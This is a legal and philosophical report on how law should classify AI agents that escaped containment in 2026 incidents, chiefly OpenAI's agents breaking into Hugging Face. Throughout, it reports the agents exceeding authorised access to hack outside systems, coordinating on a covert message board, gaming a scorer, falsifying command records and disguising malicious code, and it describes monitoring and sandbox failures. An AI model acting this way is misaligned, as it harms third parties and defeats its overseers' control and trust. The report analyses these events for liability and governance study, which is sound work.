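# How the law and governance should classify AI systems that escape containment: tool, subordinate or something else

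## What a containment failure is and what a legal classification decides

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using software tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. In 2026, agents built on models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits set by the people running them. Some broke into other organisations' computers, though no one had told them to. Lawyers, regulators and courts now have to decide what such a system counts as. It might be its company's instrument, a defective product, something like an employee, a dangerous thing in someone's keeping, part of a regulated facility, or even a bearer of legal duties itself. Each of these classifications is a legal or governance category that determines who is liable for harm and who has to keep the system under control.

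In this report, the developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the operator is whoever runs an agent at a given time. A company that tests its own models is usually both. The developer and operator are different organisations when, for example, a government institute tests a model that a company trained.

### Containment and the ways it fails

Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what an AI system can reach or do, such as an isolated test environment (a sandbox), restricted permissions or a defined task. A containment failure occurs when a system acts outside those limits. This can happen in three ways: the system breaks a barrier, a barrier is missing or misconfigured, or the system goes beyond its task using access that the operator deliberately granted.

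Some writers use "containment failure" only for broken barriers. In an August 2026 note to clients, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler put "no containment failure" beside a British incident in which the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. That meaning suits an engineer who wants to know whether a barrier held. The wider meaning is more useful for legal purposes, because the owner of a computer that an agent has entered has much the same complaint whichever limit failed. Under either meaning, the firm is right to warn that treating the incidents as one kind of event leads to the wrong repairs. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented access that the operator had chosen to give.

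How containment failed also changes the argument about fault. If a barrier broke, people argue over whether it was strong enough for the system behind it and whether earlier signs should have led the operator to strengthen it. If a barrier was missing, someone usually made a mistake in setting up the environment, and people argue over which firm made it. If an agent exceeded its task, people examine the instructions and permissions it had. One incident can involve more than one kind of failure. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox and then enters a stranger's computer has broken a barrier and exceeded its task.

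### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. The test used ExploitGym, a standard set of tasks that require a model to exploit flaws in software. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. The test environment was designed to be isolated, except for one narrow connection for installing software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed.

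OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, begins its chronology on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal software service. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that was not authorised to access it. An internal team saw some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. On 4 July the agents' traffic took down the shared service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and had a working message board again.

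Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Within a day they had administrator-level control over several groups of its machines, and the intrusion ended on 13 July. Published figures for its length vary. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's later reconstruction found about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face. Lowenstein Sandler's note gives four and a half days, which seems to cover the whole record, including the activity before the agents got inside.

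Much of the press coverage refers misleadingly to "the agent" in the singular. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that examined the agents' behaviour, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. Each agent ran in its own sandbox. Anyone classifying "the system" has to say first whether that means one agent, the model behind most of them, or the several hundred agents together with the infrastructure they used to communicate.

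Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company's monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end. Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

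Accounts differ on how OpenAI made that connection. In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is a chronology that the software developer Simon Willison compiled from a talk OpenAI gave in August. According to this chronology, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Both accounts can be true if an internal alert started the inquiry and the contact with Hugging Face completed it. In either case, Hugging Face's monitoring detected the activity several days before OpenAI's did.

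The known damage was modest for an intrusion of this depth. The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and report the matter to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's August account, the agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and entered an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Most of this information comes from the two companies, although OpenAI worked with the security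 firm CrowdStrike to check its findings.

### Three other incidents

In Anthropic's case, the barrier was missing. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

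In the British case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models internet access during a hacking exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times in July, with the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm and no escape from the sandbox.

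Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian incident from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June Australian time (18 June in some accounts), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, a delay that disappointed the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

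The Medicare case fits best under an exceeded task, because the agent bypassed restrictions on the Australian side and nothing in a research assignment permitted that. In the British case, the operator and the developers were different organizations. AISI chose the settings and ran the agents, while Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models. Irregular was also involved, so more than one organization designed the environment. If a rule made "the company behind the AI" responsible, a court would have to work out which company that is.

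### Liability after harm, control before it

A legal classification determines liability, meaning who pays after something has gone wrong, and control obligations, which are duties to prevent, detect, report or stop harmful conduct. Control obligations apply whether or not anyone ever claims damages. For example, a diner injured in a restaurant fire can sue. But the owner must also keep the emergency exits clear every evening, and an inspector who finds one blocked can impose a fine even if there has never been a fire.

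Rules about who pays for harm can be set separately from rules about precautions. A legislature could make a company pay for every break-in by its agents without prescribing any precautions, and leave the company to decide how much prevention is worthwhile. It could also require monitoring and prompt reporting without giving a hacked firm any new right to compensation. More often the two kinds of rule interact, because a judge may treat a company's failure to follow a safety rule as evidence that it was careless. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, seeks both penalties for past conduct and orders about how the company must run its tests in future.

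The incidents of 2026 show why liability alone may achieve little here. A claimant needs a loss to recover damages, and AISI found no real-world harm from actions that included an attempt to plant malicious code in public software. The claimant also needs to know what happened and who did it. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's case, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Australian agency learned of the intrusion twelve weeks late, from an email that sat unread for another day and a half. In each of these cases, only the operator or developer could tell the victim, so a duty to look and a duty to report had to come before any lawsuit. Hugging Face is the exception because it found the intruder itself, but it could not name the party responsible until OpenAI came forward.

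### The legal ideas that classifications draw on

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. If a café owner mops the floor without putting out a warning sign and a customer slips, the owner is liable because the fall was easy to foresee and prevent. If another customer had spilled a drink two seconds before the fall, the owner would probably owe nothing, because no reasonable person could have reacted in time. Liability for harm caused by an AI agent therefore depends largely on what its operator knew and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. A claimant would start with those signs, and the company's best reply would be that they made sense only in hindsight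 and that its staff did respond in early July to the part of the problem they could see.

Under strict liability that exchange hardly matters, because the defendant pays even after taking reasonable care. If a quarry company sets off explosives with every precaution and the shock still cracks a neighbour's windows, the company must pay for the glass in many legal systems. The usual justification is that a person who takes an unusual risk for profit should bear its cost. The neighbour still has to prove that the blast caused the cracks, which is easy with explosives but could be harder with an intrusion nobody can trace.

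Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. If a bakery's driver runs a red light on his delivery round and hits a cyclist, the bakery must compensate the cyclist even if it chose and trained the driver with care. The bakery is liable only if the driver did something legally wrong and did it in the course of his job. If he had taken the van without permission for a weekend trip, the bakery would normally not be liable. Both conditions are difficult to apply when software takes the driver's place.

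Criminal law adds the mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires. Someone who leaves a restaurant in another guest's coat has committed theft if she knew whose it was, but not if she thought it was hers. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from August, pointed out that the drafters of the main American computer-crime statute had people in mind, and that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A prosecutor could look for the mental element in the people who set up the test. If none of them intended or foresaw a break-in, there may be no single defendant with both the conduct and the state of mind that the crime requires.

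The last of these ideas is legal personhood. A legal person is an entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. An incorporated football club, for example, can own a minibus, sign a lease for its ground and be sued over an unpaid bill. The minibus is not a legal person, however much the club depends on it. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* notes that AI systems are not legal persons either. An AI agent therefore cannot be sued and has no money of its own to pay damages, so if the law holds only the agent liable, the victim receives no compensation.

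A company would be seeking this last result if it argued that it is not liable because its AI system acted on its own, which may be called the autonomy defence. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney interviewed by Live Science, doubted that a company could "simply say that the AI acted on its own". She is very likely right that the assertion alone would not be enough. A more careful version has a better chance because it argues that a particular legal requirement for liability is not met, for example because the company could not have foreseen the act or because no human had the necessary intent. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how the law classifies the system. It is strongest where liability requires fault or intent, and much weaker under strict liability.

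### An AI agent is not a legal agent

Much of the public argument about these incidents confuses two meanings of the word "agent". In computing, an agent is a model that receives a goal and tools and picks the steps. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control and with power to affect the principal's legal position. A property manager who signs a tenancy for a landlord is a legal agent, and the landlord is bound as if he had signed it himself. Legal agency depends on this authority rather than on intelligence, so a brilliant adviser who cannot sign for the landlord is not an agent.

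Confusing the technical and legal meanings of "agent" leads people to opposite wrong conclusions about liability. Someone who hears that "OpenAI's agents" attacked Hugging Face may suppose that OpenAI is the principal and is automatically liable for what they did. Someone who hears that the agents "went rogue" may compare them to an employee acting for his own purposes and conclude that OpenAI is not liable. Both conclusions rely on the law about people acting for other people, and neither follows from engineers calling software an agent. Even careful writers use language that sounds like agency law. Lowenstein Sandler's summary refers to "an actor operating under someone's authority", though the firm does not argue that the models were legal agents.

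Experts in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether to call the system "rogue". Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the term because the system had pursued the task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the limited sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Both were describing the same conduct, and whichever term a court used, it would still have to ask who controlled the system and who could have foreseen what it did.

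A person can also be bound by what a machine does without the machine being anyone's agent. When a coin drops in a vending machine, its owner has sold a chocolate bar, because the owner set the machine up to make that sale. An AI agent is a harder case when it does something nobody set it up to do, because it may have access without authority. Access, such as a password or an open internet connection, makes an act technically possible. A house-sitter with keys to every room still has no authority to sell the house. Legal authority comes from the principal's consent, whether he gives it expressly or leads others to believe he has.

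## Whether an escape shows that a system is more than a tool

Most of the argument that the Hugging Face break-in shows OpenAI's agents to be more than tools is wrong. Many people reason that a tool stays where its owner puts it, and the agents did not stay. To find the part of this argument that is right, it helps to ask what would make something more than a tool.

Philosophers have used at least three tests of whether something is more than a tool. One is whether we can predict its behaviour better from goals and plans than from its design. Another is whether it responds to reasons, including prohibitions. The third is whether anyone can hold it answerable. A sane adult normally passes all three, unlike a hammer, which passes none.

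### Predicting behaviour from goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them. It needs no further inner ingredient. People can easily predict an alarm clock from its design, because a clock set for seven rings at seven. A chess computer is much harder to predict this way, because no opponent can trace its calculations during a game. The opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance.

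The best evidence that it works on OpenAI's agents is a mistake the agents made. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, by studying the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts.

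Each ExploitGym task told an agent to break into a program through one named flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so submitting a calculated one would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to go through their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Predicting this required knowing what the agents took to be true, because someone who knew only how the test worked would have expected them to submit the calculated flags and stop.

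The same false belief led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The agents' notes often did not clearly explain how the attack would help.

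The agents' coordination makes it harder to say whose goal they were pursuing. One agent, which had taken over the research of the agent that started the main message board, sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. That conduct fits poorly with a goal of passing one's own task, and better with a goal of helping the group find a way to cheat.

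The agents' design also helps explain this behaviour, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over one training run, the rate at which agents probed systems outside their task went up. This explains where the habit came from and roughly predicts when it will appear. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But the agents' goals and beliefs are a better guide to the details of what they did next.

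The agents pass Dennett's test, but so does a chess computer, and Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance even to a thermostat. A system that passes behaves purposefully, but it may still be somebody's tool.

### Responding to a prohibition

A thermostat cannot be persuaded to leave the heating off for the neighbours' sake, because it cannot respond to reasons. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided that capacity into recognising reasons and acting on them. A driver who sees a no-entry sign and carries on has recognised a reason without acting on it. She is still in control of herself if a stronger reason, such as a police car behind her, would have made her stop.

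The agents generally recognized what they were allowed to do. Their instructions told them to use only the named flaw and warned that any other route would fail. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task.

Despite the prohibition, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent judged the activity malicious and kept out of it. One held a key that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, although it went on using stolen credentials. Another wanted to email the owner of a private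 dataset and asked the board first. A fellow agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

That veto shows that the agents could respond to a prohibition but gave more weight to one from the board than to one from OpenAI. They had built their own system of holds and vetoes and often respected it, though one agent allowed about forty seconds for objections and then went ahead. OpenAI's rule about the named flaw affected them mostly as a risk of disqualification, and they worked hard to look as if they had kept it. None of them tried to alert a human, and the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered it.

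### Answering for what happened

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gives two meanings of holding someone responsible. It can mean that the person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly respond to her with resentment, gratitude or similar attitudes.

The agents did some of this among themselves. They apologised for false alarms. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had given an order. But this gave Hugging Face no one to hold to account. Most of the runs had ended by the time OpenAI knew what had happened, and the company then deactivated and encrypted the research model. Even the METR investigators could not question it. A fresh run of the same model would have known about the attack only from the records.

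Punishment would have had little effect either. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own chances, one of them after a colleague asked whether it accepted "permadeath". An agent that gives up its run for the group's benefit is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of shutdown. To be answerable, an agent must last long enough for others to address it and must have something to lose. The agents fail this test more clearly than they pass either of the other two.

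### How far to trust the agents' records

Much of this evidence consists of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI controlled access to it. The investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

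In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record of what happened when it ran a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents apparently aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. They showed little sign of trying to fake their reasoning. The investigators could have missed more skilful tampering.

A less obvious weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. Even a genuine chain of thought, accurately reported, may not describe what produced the behaviour.

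A court would probably treat these notes somewhat like a defendant's diary, as good evidence where conduct bears them out. The finding about purpose is solid by that standard, because days of work match it. The claim that agents knew they were exceeding their task is also reasonably strong, because their instructions were explicit and they tried hard to disguise what they had done. However, the classification behind that claim covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The figures on motives are much less reliable, because the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

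### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias asked mainly whether any person could be held responsible for what a machine does, rather than whether the machine itself could. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, he continues, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating instructions, written or understood. The owner is responsible if a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because the understood instructions for using a candle don't cover explosions.

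Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while they run. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it follows a rule that no programmer wrote and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. If the system uses a neural network, nobody can inspect it to find out what it has learned. The error also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

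Matthias concludes that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control, blaming either would be unjust. He adds that society will not realistically give these machines up, so it faces a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. The argument does not require the machine to be an agent, so it can apply even to a lift.

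Matthias's premise about control is the most open to challenge. He means control over the particular outcome, but people are often held responsible for risks whose exact outcome they could not foresee. A landlord can be responsible for a fall on a loose stair without knowing in advance which visitor would fall. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the booby-trapped dataset that let its agents into Hugging Face on 11 July. But on 13 May an agent in training had already used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need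 to stop the run.

The case also differs from that of Matthias's lift, which learns in the customer's building, outside its maker's control, whereas OpenAI's research model picked up its habits in OpenAI's own training runs. The company also had more influence over the behaviour than it used. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Other facts partly support Matthias's argument, since the company did not have that measurement at the time, and the agents had gone on learning from one another through the message board in ways no one at OpenAI was following.

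For lawyers, the weakest step in Matthias's argument is his initial decision to treat moral responsibility and legal liability together. Strict liability does not depend on control in his sense, so a legislature can make a company pay without claiming that it deserves blame. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) accept that there are limits to predicting what a learning robot will do, and treat those limits as something responsibility policies must take into account. That seems the better way to put it, because there may be a real gap in blame without that settling the question of compensation. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

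### Supervised agents and tools by choice

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that automated systems can be agents of a limited kind but denies that this creates a gap in responsibility. In a 2018 article, *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, he argued that a self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but does so in a collaboration that people start, supervise and can end. He compared this to an adult robbing a bank with a child's help, where the adult is the one to blame even if the child does most of the work.

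Part of Nyholm's view fits the Hugging Face case well. People at OpenAI set the goal, started the runs and had the power to stop them. But there was little supervision in the everyday sense. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test did not appear particularly well monitored, and the agents deferred mainly to one another. Nyholm's view can still hold if supervision is a role that someone keeps whatever they are doing at the time. A lifeguard asleep in his chair is still the lifeguard, and people blame him because he was asleep. But then OpenAI's responsibility rests mainly on its duty to supervise, which would bind it just as firmly if its agents, like a lift, pursued no goals.

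Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, prefers not to describe machines as agents. Her provocatively titled 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* argues that people determine what a robot does, either directly or by deciding how it learns, and should therefore build robots as tools and answer for them. An escape cannot refute this rule for builders, though it is evidence that one of them failed to follow it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a similar point about OpenAI in Scientific American: "You have to be able to contain it."

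Persistence makes these systems useful but also hard to keep as tools, which is a difficulty for Bryson. OpenAI describes it as crucial for complex work, but found that the longer its models worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. A developer may not know how to keep the usefulness without this behavior. Bryson's rule still implies that a developer that cannot keep a system a tool should not run it where it can reach other people's computers. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to stop using learning machines, but a developer gives up much less by declining to run one particular test.

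*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) argues that "tool" and "person" are too crude to be the only categories. It proposes sorting systems by how deeply they take part in computing, the physical world, human relationships and thinking, with special weight on relationships. OpenAI's agents had no bodies and hardly any human relationships, so they would probably fall into the lowest tier, "Confined Actors". The scheme shows that someone can reject the idea that AI systems are mere tools and still attach no importance to whether they escape.

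### A burst dam, an escaped dog and a disobedient employee

An escape, by itself, is evidence about the barrier and the force behind it. When a dam bursts, the water may do enormous damage, but nobody concludes that it wanted to leave. In Anthropic's tests, the expected barrier to the internet was missing, so the fact that the models reached outside systems is, on its own, especially weak evidence of what kind of thing they are.

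An escaped dog is different because of how it escapes. It tries the gate, digs if the gate won't open, and heads for the butcher's. People rightly explain this by what the dog wants. The dog may even hesitate at a command it has learned. But nobody can ask it to justify itself afterwards, and its owner has to answer to the butcher for any damage.

An employee's disobedience counts as evidence of agency only because other things are already true of her. She understands the order, could have followed it and can explain why she did not. Her employer can argue with her or dismiss her, and the person she harmed can sue her. None of this is true of a vending machine, so one that keeps a customer's money has not disobeyed anyone.

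OpenAI's agents are hard to place in this series. They resemble the employee because they understood the limit better than any dog could and planned a way around it, but afterwards they could no more answer for themselves than the dog could. The evidence for their agency is their planning and adapting, and it would have been nearly as strong if they had done all of it inside the sandbox on a permitted target. The escape drew attention to abilities the agents already had.

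The experts in Scientific American who disagreed over the word "rogue" were also divided on whether the agents had disobeyed. Woodward thought they had done what they were asked, by cheating, whereas Hobbhahn counted hacking another company among the plainly unacceptable ways to do it. Both can be right, because the agents were told both to get the flag and to get it through the named flaw. They served the goal but broke the rule, much as a salesman does when he is told to meet a target without paying bribes and meets it by paying one. Training had sometimes rewarded such shortcuts, so the agents may also have been doing what they had been trained to do.

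Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, argued in Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps that people left in its instructions. This may well describe the Medicare incident, which began as ordinary research. It fits ExploitGym less well, since the instructions there had closed the relevant gap and the agents discussed the restriction at length.

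### Agency without legal standing

A system has agency in the descriptive sense if it pursues goals, adjusts its plans and perhaps takes some account of reasons. Legal standing is a status that a legal system grants for its own purposes. Agency and legal standing often don't coincide. A shell company with no staff or activity can be a defendant, but a dog cannot, even though it has purposes.

A judge could therefore accept everything the METR investigators found about purpose and coordination and still consistently treat the agents as OpenAI's instrument. Something is an "instrument" in the legal sense if another party is responsible for it, even if it has aims of its own and so is not a "tool" in the philosopher's sense. Whether the law should give AI systems duties of their own is a separate question that depends on what the change would achieve, and evidence about the agents' reasoning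 cannot settle it.

The evidence also matters to a court because a company that knows its systems look for ways around obstacles has to plan for that, just as the owner of a dog that digs has to think about the bottom of the fence as well as the gate. The more convincingly a company argues that its agents pursue their own goals, the harder it is to explain why it relied on them to stay contained.

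## The system as its company's instrument: intent, negligence and computer-crime law

If an AI agent is its operator's instrument, whatever the agent does counts as something the operator did. When a builder knocks down a neighbour's wall with a digger, that counts as the builder's act. Any state of mind the law requires must also be a person's, so a court asks whether the builder aimed at the wall or simply failed to look.

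American law already treats software this way in areas where state of mind matters little. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's guide for businesses, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, a program can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity.

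Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and the company could owe money for a wrong answer even if it meant no harm. Hacking laws are harder to apply because they mostly depend on what someone intended or knew. They still work well when a person orders the break-in. A man who tells an agent to break into his former employer's payroll system has broken in as surely as if he had typed the commands himself, but nobody gave OpenAI's agents an order like that.

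### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American statute against hacking, is a criminal law, but victims of a violation can also sue. One provision covers people who obtain information from a computer they had no right to enter. In August 2026, federal appeals judge Smith (2026) listed five things a claimant must prove under this provision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, and obtained information as a result. The computer must be a "protected" one, and the losses must reach $5,000 within a year.

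Hugging Face could probably prove the last four. It had not authorised OpenAI to enter its internal systems, and the agents reached internal data. Nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as a "protected computer", because the term includes machines used in interstate communication. Rebuilding servers and hiring forensic specialists would normally cost far more than $5,000.

The first element, intentional access, is the problem. Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. If the agents were OpenAI's instrument, then OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers, but it must also have intended to. The staff who launched the test wanted the agents to attack practice targets, and no evidence has emerged that any of them wanted the agents inside Hugging Face. The agents' own purposes cannot supply the missing intent, because the offence requires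 the same defendant to have both accessed the computer and intended to, and the statute's word for a defendant, "whoever", covers people, companies and other associations.

Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. A man who shoots at his rival and kills a bystander is guilty of murder, although he never meant to hit the bystander. But his intent transfers only because he was trying to kill someone. OpenAI's staff were more like people at a shooting range, since they intended an attack on targets they were entitled to attack.

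Other parts of the Act have similar difficulties. One requires intent to defraud, and another requires knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage. Cohen and colleagues see more promise in a provision about a person who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world. They may be right about recklessness, but that standard applies only to the damage, and the provision still requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally.

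The two cited precedents have the same limitation, which is that the defendants planned the access even though they didn't plan the damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a trial court allowed a claim against Porsche to go ahead over a remote software update that the company meant to send but that had caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system.

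A prosecutor would also need to find an employee who knew enough, because a company's knowledge and intent come from its employees. At OpenAI the knowledge was spread among different staff, and the leaders who handled the later security response lacked part of it. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees had separately known. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and even where courts accept it, it cannot prove an intention that no employee had.

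Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he said that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Most criminal lawyers would call that knowledge, which is a higher standard than recklessness. But even proving recklessness would not be enough under the CFAA, because the Act does not seem to contain an offence of recklessly entering a computer.

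In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. The order may lead prosecutors to bring more cases, but it cannot remove an element of the offence. Britain has a similar gap. A person commits the basic offence in its Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend unauthorised access. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya asked in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be an offence too.

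### Crimes committed through someone else

Criminal law has long convicted people who get others to commit their crimes. If a man gives his wife's nurse poison and says it is medicine, and the wife dies after the nurse gives her a dose, the husband is guilty of murder just as if he had given it himself. The nurse is not guilty of murder because she did not know it was poison, and lawyers call her an "innocent agent". American federal law has a broader version of the rule, under which anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act can be punished as if he had committed it.

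This rule would fit some crimes involving AI very well. For example, a man who wants his former employer's payroll data might tell an AI agent that the company has hired him to test its security. If the agent breaks in because of this lie, the man is guilty.

The rule requires a guilty person who uses an innocent one, and nobody at OpenAI seems to fit that description. The Hugging Face case reverses the poisoning case in one respect, because METR's investigators found that the agents generally recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, while the people running them did not know what was happening. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI caused the attack by giving the agents tasks they could not solve and switching off the filters. That may be true in the everyday sense of "cause", but wilfully causing a crime takes more than carelessness.

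### California's "causes to be accessed"

California's hacking law, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, is easier to apply to an AI agent. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. A claimant would not need to show that OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's servers, only that it caused the entry, for example by building and running the agents. The claimant also would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the entry to happen. A shopkeeper who keeps sending out his delivery vans after seeing that they block a neighbour's gate every morning is knowingly blocking the gate, even if he would rather not.

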